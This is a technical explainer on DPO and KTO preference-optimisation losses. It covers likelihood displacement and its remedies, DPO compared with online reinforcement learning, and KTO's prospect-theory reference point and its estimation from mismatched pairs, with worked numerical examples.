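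This is strong evidence that displacement can do serious harm, but the dataset was close to a worst case, because the two responses in most pairs hardly differed in the respect that mattered. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many other projects, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

Mathematics may be more vulnerable, because few responses to a problem are correct and the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

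### Remedies

One remedy is to choose better pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered the rates again. This remedy therefore means discarding at least 85% of the data, which may be acceptable when the discarded pairs carry little information. DPO also avoided displacement on a dataset of human-labelled responses from many different models.

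Another option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, −log π_θ(y_w|x), which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. In the same refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Pipano and colleagues changed the divergence in the RLHF objective. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides β for each response by that response's probability ratio, π_θ/π_ref. A response with log-ratio r then contributes βr × exp(−r) to the scaled margin, instead of the βr it contributes in DPO. If β is 0.1 and the preferred response stays at a log-ratio of zero, then to reach a scaled margin of 2.5, the rejected response's log-ratio must fall by 25 nats under DPO but only about 2.4 under SquaredPO. A fall in the preferred response's log-ratio also reduces the scaled margin more under SquaredPO.

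They compared the two losses by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, 4.21% did. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with those of the model before training:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
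| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly prevented the damage from long training, but its win rate never rose far above 50%, which means almost no improvement over the original model by the judge's ratings. DPO's win rate was slightly higher after one pass, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO hyperparameters without tuning them for SquaredPO, and trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA).

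In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine several fixes in one loss that doesn't use a reference model. One term raises the preferred response's log-probability, and another penalises very low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens. This second term makes sense because a rejected answer usually contains correct grammar and partly valid reasoning, which the policy should keep. They report better benchmark results than DPO on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

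### Pairs that the reference model ranks the other way

The gap h also equals the policy's margin, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), minus the same margin under the reference model. Splitting h by model instead of by response makes it easier to see what happens when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues call such pairs pessimistic in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026). In their example, β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's margin has reached −1. The gap is then 2 and the weight is 0.119, so the gradient has already shrunk considerably, but the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. They call this premature satisfaction.

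The "mismatch" in their title is between training, where DPO measures the margin relative to the reference model, and inference, where the policy generates text without a reference model. It is unrelated to KTO's mismatched prompt-response pairs.

At the usual β of 0.1, the margins in the example would leave the weight at 0.45, so the effect is small. The effect becomes large when margins reach tens of nats, as they can with long responses. With a reference margin of −50 and a policy margin of −10, the weight is 0.018.

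Pessimistic pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback for three models built on Llama-3-8B. Stronger reference models had fewer pessimistic pairs, but even for the strongest, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic.

I don't think all of these pairs show a mistake by the reference model. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses usually score lower, and a pair can be pessimistic simply because the better answer is longer. The fading also doesn't contradict DPO's derivation, since the optimum itself may favour the rejected response, as in Yang and colleagues' example. Practitioners still have to decide how far to trust the reference model on such pairs.

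HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example with β = 1, this raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73. In a comparison that changed nothing else, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The policy trained with HyPO also ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 55.9% with DPO.

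Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, but those runs also used a better reference model and required a wider margin on every pair. On two Llama-3 models, the full method scored 8.9 percentage points higher than DPO on average, and removing both additions lowered the score by 4.2 points. Clipping the reference margin therefore accounts for about half of the gain. They also warn that when a label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO does.

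### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the 22 runs on IMDb film reviews, DPO had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The other two tasks were summarisation and dialogue, where no one can measure the true reward.

The summarisation experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate dropped much more than DPO's.

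In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of cases. With a sample of 272, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its prompt included a request for a concise summary, but 47% of the time when the prompt didn't mention length.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the same two models on a different kind of text, news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Both usually lost to the reference summaries, but DPO kept its lead, with a win rate of 0.36 at temperature 0 compared with 0.26 for PPO.

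The dialogue experiment had no good PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried an existing PPO model trained on the same dialogue data, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they had started DPO from. They therefore compared DPO with generating 128 responses to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO performed about as well as this method, which takes much more compute.

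These results were good evidence for DPO as a simpler alternative to PPO on small models. They couldn't show how DPO would compare with well-tuned reinforcement learning on larger models, and they didn't settle whether a fixed dataset is enough.

### DPO against online reinforcement learning

In its original form, DPO is an offline method, meaning that the responses exist before training starts. As the policy changes, its own answers may look less and less like those in the dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* calls this standard DPO's primary limitation. Online DPO generates several new responses at each step, scores them with a reward model, and applies the DPO loss to the best and the worst. This keeps the same loss but brings back the sampling and the reward model that DPO had removed.

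In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of fresh responses by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varying only how often the model that generates responses received the policy's latest weights. In offline DPO it never received them, so all responses came from the starting model. They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

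| Training method | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. The other two benchmarks measure instruction following, with GPT-4o as the judge here. Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics and instruction following.

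Online DPO was level with GRPO on mathematics, slightly ahead on AlpacaEval and slightly behind on Arena-Hard. Offline DPO was well behind both, which suggests that stale data, rather than the loss, was the main reason it did worse in this experiment. Perfectly fresh data was unnecessary for mathematics, where accuracy was 58.9% with the generator refreshed only once every 100 updates.

Even offline DPO improved mathematics performance here, so the harm that earlier papers reported is not inevitable. Each mathematics pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, a distinction that most of the refusal pairs lacked. In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the preferred responses' log-probabilities did not fall substantially, and adding a supervised term did not help. Clearer distinctions within pairs may have helped as much as fresh responses did, since Razin and colleagues' models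 also generated their own training pairs, though only once, and still showed severe displacement.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent instability when training online with DPO. If they didn't update the reference model along with the policy, responses on mathematics could become extremely short. Training online on chat prompts alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. All the runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the near-tie between DPO and GRPO may not hold at other scales.

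DPO is still useful when preference pairs already exist and generating new ones would be slow or expensive. Yuan and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for offline preference alignment, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) catalogue many variants in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. As of 2026, Hugging Face supports DPO for models that call external tools and models that take images as input, though this doesn't show how many developers use it.

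DPO also appears inside larger systems. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DPO to fine-tune a language model that writes plans for an agent. With DPO, the agent had a success rate of 0.21 and left 166 instructions unsolved, compared with 0.18 and 175 with GRPO. That is a small difference on one task, but choosing the better of two plans is close to the comparison in DPO's loss.

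## What replaces the rejected response when each response is labelled alone?

KTO subtracts the average log-ratio of the responses the policy would write to the same prompt, instead of the rejected response's log-ratio that DPO subtracts. This average and the labelled response's log-ratio both contain the unknown constant log Z(x), so it cancels as it does in DPO.

In KTO, the average changes only how much each example counts during training, not whether an update raises or lowers a response's probability. This matters for the theorems about KTO.

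### Why the log-ratio is not enough

Under the optimal policy, each response has the log-ratio

log-ratio = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

We can't recover the reward from a single log-ratio without log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt. In the three-response example, where β is 1 and A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, C has a log-ratio of 0.973. If a second prompt is identical except that its rewards are 3, 4 and 5, its worst response has a log-ratio of −1.027, which is lower than C's even though its reward of 3 is higher.

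A log-ratio of zero doesn't separate above-average responses from below-average ones. At the optimum, it corresponds to a reward of β log Z(x), which is 1.027 for the first prompt, while the optimal policy's average reward is 1.350. If there were also a very rare response with a reward of 1.2, its log-ratio would be about 0.17, even though its reward is below the policy's average.

### Gains and losses in prospect theory

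Ethayarajh and colleagues took their dividing line from prospect theory. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky proposed this value function for an outcome z and a reference point z_ref:

v(z) = (z − z_ref)^α if z is above z_ref

v(z) = −λ(z_ref − z)^α if z is below z_ref

They fitted it to experiments in which people stated the certain sum they would accept in place of a gamble. The median values were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With these values, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a gain of $200 is worth 105.9, which is less than twice as much (diminishing sensitivity). A loss of $100 is worth −129.5, more than twice the size of the value of a $100 gain (loss aversion).

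The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out of KTO because people never see the full distribution of a language model's responses. They also concede that people almost certainly value text differently from money, so the theory is a source of ideas for KTO but not evidence that its loss is the right one.

### What makes a loss human-aware

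Ethayarajh and colleagues call a loss "human-aware" if we can write it in the form

loss = constant − scale × v(r_θ(x, y) − the average of r_θ over some reference responses)

Here r_θ is a reward computed from the policy, the scale is positive, and v is a value function that never decreases and is concave for gains. The definition doesn't require loss aversion. It doesn't require diminishing sensitivity to losses either, because a minority of people in the early experiments were risk-averse about losses as well as gains.

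DPO fits this definition. Its reward is β times the log-ratio, its value function is log σ, and its only reference response is y_l, the rejected response to the same prompt. With β = 0.1, a preferred response has a value of −0.69 when its log-ratio equals the rejected response's, −0.31 when it is 10 nats higher and −1.31 when it is 10 nats lower. Falling 10 nats behind therefore lowers the value by 0.62, more than the 0.38 gained by moving 10 nats ahead. DPO's loss thus implies loss aversion, although its derivation does not use prospect theory.

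The definition leaves the choice of reference responses largely open. The revised proof shows that PPO's clipped loss qualifies as human-aware by using a mixture of the policy and the reference model, chosen to make the average log-ratio zero rather than to reflect what people expect from a response. "Human-aware" therefore describes a mathematical form that a loss can have without any evidence about human judgement.

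Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether human-aware losses work better. On seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, they compared two such losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two other methods. One was conditional fine-tuning, which marks good and bad responses with special tokens, and the other was SLiC, a margin loss with an added fine-tuning term. The human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The four methods differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the reference point or the value function caused the difference.

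The offline PPO runs gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one a reward of −1. They performed about as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. This suggested that a good-or-bad signal might be enough if the loss used it well, and it led to KTO.

### The ideal reference point

For a prompt x, KTO's ideal z0 is KL(π_θ || π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. To see what this achieves, suppose the policy has reached the optimum, π*, and write R(x) for its expected reward on the prompt. Averaging the formula for the log-ratio over the policy's responses gives

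z0 = R(x)/β − log Z(x)

and subtracting this from the log-ratio of a particular response gives

log-ratio − z0 = (r(x, y) − R(x))/β

The two copies of log Z(x) cancel. A response counts as a gain if its reward is higher than the policy's expected reward on the same prompt, and as a loss if it is lower. For the three-response example, z0 is 0.323 and R(x) is 1.350:

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Log-ratio − z0 | Reward − R(x) |
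|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.027 | −1.350 | −1.350 |
| B | 1 | −0.027 | −0.350 | −0.350 |
| C | 2 | 0.973 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The last two columns agree because β is 1. Adding 3 to every reward also adds 3 to R(x), so neither column changes.

The cancellation requires a z0 for the same prompt, because log Z generally differs between prompts. In practice, KTO estimates a single z0 from mismatched pairs that span several prompts, so the cancellation is no longer exact. An earlier version of the KTO paper included the other prompts in the definition of z0, but the current version uses them only to estimate it. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on KTO to train models that write code, also defines z0 for a single prompt.

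The result also requires the policy to be optimal. Before then, log-ratio − z0 compares a response's implicit reward with the policy's average implicit reward. Any constant that depends only on the prompt still cancels, but the implicit rewards may be wrong. At the start of training, the implicit rewards and z0 are all zero, so every response is exactly on the dividing line.

### How this compares with DPO's baseline

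KTO subtracts z0, which is the average log-ratio that DPO's rejected responses would have if they were sampled from the current policy. In practice, these responses usually come from somewhere else, and DPO subtracts the log-ratio of one of them at a time.

With only two possible responses we can write the relation exactly. Let p be the policy's probability of the first response, and h its log-ratio minus the second one's. Since z0 is p times the first log-ratio plus (1 − p) times the second,

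first log-ratio − z0 = (1 − p)h

second log-ratio − z0 = −ph

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives the factor 1 − p for a classifier with two outcomes and a reference probability of 0.5. In that case h is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and the values are:

| p | z0 | First log-ratio − z0 | Second log-ratio − z0 | DPO's gap h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
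| 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.277 | −1.109 | 1.386 |
| 0.95 | 0.495 | 0.147 | −2.797 | 2.944 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.046 | −4.549 | 4.595 |

DPO's gap keeps growing as the first response becomes more likely. In KTO, the first response's log-ratio exceeds z0 by at most 0.28 nats, when the response's probability p is about 0.78. Beyond that point the difference shrinks, because z0 is the policy's average log-ratio and approaches the first response's log-ratio as the policy comes to give that response nearly every time.

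A language model has so many possible responses that each one has a tiny probability, so making one more likely hardly changes z0. z0 rises when the policy's responses change more generally.

### The KTO loss

To turn this comparison into a loss, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the Kahneman-Tversky value function. They found the power α hard to optimise, probably in part because the function becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, and used the logistic function σ instead. It is also concave for gains and convex for losses, but it levels off completely. They also replaced λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones:

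v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(log-ratio − z0)) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z0 − log-ratio)) if y is undesirable

L_KTO(θ) = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

Here λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label, and only keeps the loss from going below zero. If β is 0.1, both weights are 1, z0 is 2 nats and a response has a log-ratio of 12, the loss is 0.27 for a desirable response and 0.73 for an undesirable one.

KTO's weights λ_D and λ_U work differently from λ in prospect theory, although the KTO paper describes them as controlling loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's λ multiplies outcomes below the reference point, whereas KTO's weights depend on the label, so a desirable response has the weight λ_D on both sides of z0. Both weights are 1 by default and σ is symmetric, so a desirable response gains 0.23 by moving 10 nats above z0 and loses 0.23 by moving 10 nats below it. KTO therefore has no loss aversion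 by default, while DPO does.

KTO has one clear advantage over DPO because its loss doesn't depend only on the gap between two responses. In an earlier example, the preferred response had a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one had −30, and DPO gave this pair the same loss as a pair with log-ratios of 12.5 and −12.5. With z0 = 0 and the same β of 0.1, KTO's losses on the two responses add up to 0.67 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. Because responses share parameters, training can still lower the probability of a good response, but KTO's loss on that response then rises.

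*PIPA* (2025) shows that we can also read the KTO loss as label prediction. Take β = 1 and both weights equal to 1, and suppose that good responses to a prompt follow the policy's distribution while bad ones follow the reference model's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given response is good is

π_θ(y|x) P(good|x) / (π_θ(y|x) P(good|x) + π_ref(y|x) P(bad|x))

If the odds of a bad response against a good one are exp(z0), this simplifies to σ(log-ratio − z0). KTO then maximises the average probability of the correct label, whereas ordinary logistic regression would maximise the average log-probability.

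Under this reading, z0 represents an assumed share of bad responses. A z0 of 0.323 corresponds to 58% and a z0 of 3 to 95%. But the actual share depends on the data, and a developer could estimate it by counting labels. It should not rise as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Another difficulty is that people may give a thumbs-up to any answer that helped them, however good the policy's other answers are. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible answers, and people would label all three desirable. The log-ratio minus z0 averages zero over the policy's own responses, so the three log-ratios can't all rise above z0. Each update pushes one answer's probability up, but the probabilities must sum to 1. If the training responses are sampled from the current policy and weighted equally, the updates cancel exactly on average, and the policy learns nothing about which answer is best.

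### Which examples count most?

Write u for β(log-ratio − z0). With z0 held fixed, the gradient of the loss on one example is

−λ_D β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π_θ(y|x) if y is desirable

+λ_U β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π_θ(y|x) if y is undesirable

Gradient descent therefore pushes the log-probability of a desirable response up and that of an undesirable response down. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is largest at the reference point and falls off on both sides, whereas DPO's factor, σ(−βh), falls off only when the pair is already in the right order. For β = 0.1, with "distance" meaning log-ratio − z0 in KTO and the gap h in DPO, the factors are:

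| Distance in nats | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −10 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A desirable response 50 nats below z0 has almost no influence in KTO, whereas a preferred response 50 nats behind the rejected one has nearly the greatest possible influence in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's behaviour helps with noisy feedback, because a desirable response with a very low implicit reward may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that KTO can ignore examples that are hard but correct, and so underfit.

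This protection is absent at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and every example has the same factor of 0.25, whether or not its label is correct. A mislabelled example loses influence only after the rest of the data has moved its log-ratio far in the direction opposite to its label. That may never happen if many examples share the same labelling mistake.

To reduce underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor at 50 nats from 0.007 to 0.235. The gradient is also multiplied by β, which falls tenfold, so the gradient on that example becomes about 3.5 times as large.

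### Why no gradient flows through z0

The KL divergence depends on the policy's parameters, so an exact derivative of the loss would include a term for z0. KTO leaves this term out. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this makes training more stable, and that z0 is there only to control when the loss saturates.

The signs in the loss suggest why the extra term would cause trouble. The loss on a desirable response falls when z0 falls, so a gradient through z0 would pull the policy towards the reference model. The loss on an undesirable response falls when z0 rises, so the gradient would push the policy away from the reference model. Any change that raised the KL divergence would help lower this second loss, even one that made the policy write nonsense.

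Even the pull towards the reference model could work against the label. In the two-response example, suppose the only training example is the first response, labelled desirable. Its lead over z0 peaks when p is about 0.78, so above that value the full gradient would lower the response's probability.

With z0 held fixed, the direction of each push depends only on the label, and z0 affects only its size. Suppose β is 0.1, a desirable response has a log-ratio of 20 and an undesirable one has −20. When z0 is 0, the factor that scales the push is 0.105 for both. Raising z0 to 20 strengthens the push on the desirable response, with a factor of 0.25, and weakens the push on the undesirable one, with a factor of 0.018.

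KTO doesn't differentiate the KL divergence, so no part of its update favours a precise change over a blunt one. This weakens one explanation Ethayarajh and colleagues give for KTO. They say that if the policy raises the reward of a desirable response bluntly, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't fall, which forces the policy to learn exactly what makes the response good. The loss does stay high in that case, but the desirable examples keep their large weights and training keeps raising their rewards.

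### Do equal preferences mean equal utility?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to help explain why KTO can match or beat DPO on the same data. They have revised the proofs and wording since publication, but not the claims.

Adding the same amount f(x) to every reward for a prompt x changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley-Terry preferences. According to Theorem 4.2, this shift can still change human utility, so a policy that fits preferences perfectly may not maximise utility. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

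The proof uses the same reference point, z0, to value both the original and the shifted rewards. For example, with β = 1, response C has a reward of 2 and the reference point is 1.350, so C's value is σ(0.650) = 0.66. If we add 3 to every reward and keep the reference point at 1.350, C's value becomes σ(3.650) = 0.97. But the shift also raises the policy's expected reward by 3, to 4.350. If we recompute the reference point, C's value is σ(0.650) again.

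KTO's ideal reference point is an expected reward for the same prompt, so it cancels the shift that the theorem relies on. The theorem fits better if people compare an answer with what they have seen on many other prompts, because a shift on one prompt would then barely move their reference point. Even so, the theorem only shows that fitting preferences is different from maximising utility. We would need further evidence to conclude that KTO's policy gives people more utility than DPO's.

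### When annotators contradict each other

Theorem 4.3 concerns a prompt with two responses, where a proportion p > 1/2 of annotators prefer y_a and the rest prefer y_b. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of y_a by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), so it still produces y_b more often if the reference model favours y_b strongly enough. According to the theorem, the optimal KTO policy always produces y_a if λ_D = λ_U.

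For DPO the claim is correct. With 60% agreement and β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or 57.7, so DPO makes the minority response the more likely one only if the reference model gives it more than 57.7 times the probability of the majority response. That threshold is a difference of only 4.05 nats in log-probability, and for long responses the difference under the reference model can reach tens of nats.

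This outcome is less clearly a failure. As in Yang and colleagues' example, the policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, and 60% agreement means a reward gap of just 0.41. A developer who wants the majority to count for more can lower β. At β = 0.05, the reference model would have to favour the minority response by more than 3,300 to 1 for this outcome to occur.

For KTO, the proof turns each preference into one desirable and one undesirable label. With both weights equal to λ, and u_a and u_b standing for the two responses' values of u, the total loss is

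λ[1 − (2p − 1)(σ(u_a) − σ(u_b))]

Since p is above one half, the loss falls whenever u_a rises or u_b falls. According to the proof, the best policy gives all its probability to y_a.

This establishes only the direction of KTO's updates. The two values of u can't move freely, because both contain z0, which depends on the policy. In the two-response example with a reference probability of 0.5, if we recompute z0 for each policy and set β = 1, the loss is lowest when the probability of y_a is about 99.5%. At β = 0.1, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%. KTO's actual updates hold z0 fixed, so they push towards the majority response without limit in both cases, although the pushes become weaker.

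DPO's optimum therefore balances preferences against the reference model, while KTO's update keeps favouring the majority response. The size of the majority affects how fast KTO moves, but even with 51% agreement it moves towards giving y_a every time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for abandoning the reference model when preferences are unanimous. By the same reasoning, KTO moves towards abandoning it whenever there is any majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

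The condition that λ_D = λ_U also matters, because the net push on y_a is proportional to pλ_D − (1 − p)λ_U. If a developer set λ_D to 1 and λ_U to 2.25, Kahneman and Tversky's measured figure for loss aversion, KTO would push down even the majority's choice unless more than 69% of annotators preferred it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should work better on preferences with little noise and few intransitive cycles, and that KTO has the better worst case when there is more of either. The theorem supports only part of this advice, because it covers disagreement about a single pair and a cycle needs at least three responses. In a perfectly balanced cycle, where each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, KTO's updates cancel and DPO's optimal reward gaps are all zero, so both methods leave the policy at the reference model. When annotators disagree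 about a single pair, KTO's worst case is better only if the majority is right and the reference model is wrong.

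## How is the reference point estimated from mismatched pairs?

KTO estimates z0 by pairing each prompt in a microbatch with a response that belongs to another prompt, then averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. This takes little compute because KTO doesn't have to generate any new text. However, the average generally differs from the KL divergence that defines z0, even with unlimited data. KTO also uses the same value for every prompt in the microbatch.

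### The algorithm

Let a microbatch contain prompts x1 to xm, with responses y1 to ym. Ethayarajh and colleagues compute z0 in five steps:

1. Shift the responses by one place to form the mismatched pairs (x1, y2), (x2, y3), …, (xm, y1).
2. Score each pair under the policy and the reference model, and subtract the two log-probabilities to get a log-ratio.
3. Average the m log-ratios.
4. If the average is negative, replace it with zero. This is called clamping.
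5. Use the result as z0 for every example in the microbatch, and treat it as a constant when computing gradients.

As a formula, with y_(m+1) standing for y_1,

z0 = max(0, (1/m) Σ_i (log π_θ(y_(i+1)|x_i) − log π_ref(y_(i+1)|x_i)))

This calculation does not use the labels. Each example needs four log-probabilities, because the policy and the reference model each score the prompt once with its own response and once with a mismatched one. Only the policy's log-probability for the prompt's own response needs a gradient.

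Here is a microbatch of four, with β = 0.1 and both loss weights equal to 1. The log-ratios are made up for illustration.

| Example | Label | Matched log-ratio | Mismatched pair | Mismatched log-ratio | Matched log-ratio − z0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desirable | 12 | (x1, y2) | −1 | 11 | 0.25 |
| 2 | undesirable | −9 | (x2, y3) | 4 | −10 | 0.27 |
| 3 | desirable | 15 | (x3, y4) | −2 | 14 | 0.20 |
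| 4 | undesirable | −20 | (x4, y1) | 3 | −21 | 0.11 |

The four mismatched log-ratios add up to 4, so z0 is 1. KTO subtracts this same z0 from every matched log-ratio, rather than subtracting each example's own mismatched value.

In a second illustrative microbatch, the mismatched log-ratios are −6, −2, −3 and −1. Their average is −3, so clamping sets the reference point to 0 and the matched log-ratios go into the loss unchanged.

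Small errors in z0 have little effect at this β. If z0 were 0 instead of 1 in the first microbatch, the factor that scales example 1's gradient would fall by about 5%, from 0.187 to 0.178. An error of 20 nats would matter far more, as the earlier example with z0 = 20 showed.

The shift only works if neighbouring examples have different prompts. When the data come from preference pairs, two neighbours may be the good and bad responses to the same prompt, in which case the "mismatched" response is a real answer to that prompt. With a microbatch of one, the shift pairs the response with its own prompt. A response with a log-ratio of 12 then gets a z0 of 12, so it is exactly at the reference point however much the policy has changed. For this reason, a 2025 version of Hugging Face's KTO code rejects a batch size of one.

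### Why not use the policy's own responses, or the matched ones?

Sampling responses from the policy would give an unbiased estimate, but KTO avoids this because it is slow. Generating a 200-token response takes 200 steps, whereas scoring an existing response takes one pass through the network. Online reinforcement learning has to generate text anyway, so it can reuse that text to measure the divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines divergence estimators that use the policy's own samples.

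Ethayarajh and colleagues reject averaging the log-ratios of the matched responses, although this would need no extra computation because KTO already scores those responses. Someone chose them for being good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. Training also directly pushes these log-ratios up for desirable responses and down for undesirable ones.

In the first microbatch, the matched log-ratios average −0.5. If we replace the fourth response with a desirable one that has a log-ratio of 14, the average rises to 8. A baseline computed from matched pairs would therefore shift with the mix of labels in each microbatch. Each response's log-ratio would also be compared against a baseline that includes a quarter of that same log-ratio.

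Mismatched pairs avoid most of this. No loss term rewards or penalises y2 as an answer to x1, so the probability of y2 after x1 changes only because the network shares parameters between prompts. We expect these changes to be smaller than those that training directly targets, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Does the availability heuristic justify the estimate?

Ethayarajh and colleagues know that their estimate is biased, and they defend it with an idea from psychology, the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer hasn't seen the full range of answers the model could give. They judge what is normal from the few answers they happen to remember, so a realistic reference point would also be biased.

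I think the heuristic gives a reason to accept a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but it doesn't explain why that estimate should come from mismatched pairs. Chatbot users saw y2 as an answer to x2, not x1, so if remembered answers set the reference point, the natural substitute would be the matched pairs that Ethayarajh and colleagues reject.

The bias also runs in the wrong direction for the analogy. Very good and very bad answers are probably easier to remember than ordinary ones, so availability would give extreme answers more weight, but KTO uses mismatched pairs to keep extreme log-ratios out of the estimate.

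The practical argument is stronger. KTO needs a number that takes little compute to estimate, stays fairly stable and roughly tracks the policy's overall drift. It uses that number only to set how much each example counts, so an approximate value may be good enough. That has to be tested in training runs and can't be settled by appealing to psychology.

### What the average measures

Fix a prompt x and draw responses y from any distribution μ. To find the average log-ratio, add and subtract log μ(y):

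E_μ[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

= E_μ[log μ(y) − log π_ref(y|x)] − E_μ[log μ(y) − log π_θ(y|x)]

= KL(μ || π_ref) − KL(μ || π_θ)

The average log-ratio therefore measures how much closer the policy is to μ than the reference model is. If μ is the policy, the second divergence is zero and the average equals KL(π_θ || π_ref), the quantity KTO is meant to estimate. For any other μ, the average can be too low, too high or negative.

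The earlier two-response example illustrates all of these. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2:

| Distribution μ | KL of μ from π_ref | KL of μ from π_θ | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2), the policy | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the reference model | 0 | 0.223 | −0.223 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.037 | 0.331 |

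When the responses come from π_ref, as in the row for the reference model, the average is −KL(π_ref || π_θ), which can never be positive. The average tends to become more negative as the policy moves further from π_ref, and clamping sets it to zero. More samples wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely.

The PyTorch documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a KL estimator, contains the same warning. The estimator is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution whose divergence the developer wants to measure.

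For mismatched pairs, μ is the distribution of responses to other prompts in the dataset. These responses are very unlikely under both the policy and the reference model. Suppose the prompt asks for a pasta recipe and the mismatched response explains why the sky is blue. The reference model might give this response a log-probability of −600, and the policy −599. The log-ratio is then 1, a small difference between two large numbers that have little to do with how the policy answers requests for recipes.

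The estimate is likely to be too low. Suppose training teaches the policy to give better recipes when asked for a recipe and better physics explanations when asked about physics. The policy's own answers then have positive log-ratios on average, so the KL divergence rises. But this training needn't make a physics explanation any more likely after a request for a recipe, so the estimate from mismatched pairs can leave out nearly all of the change. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the divergence.

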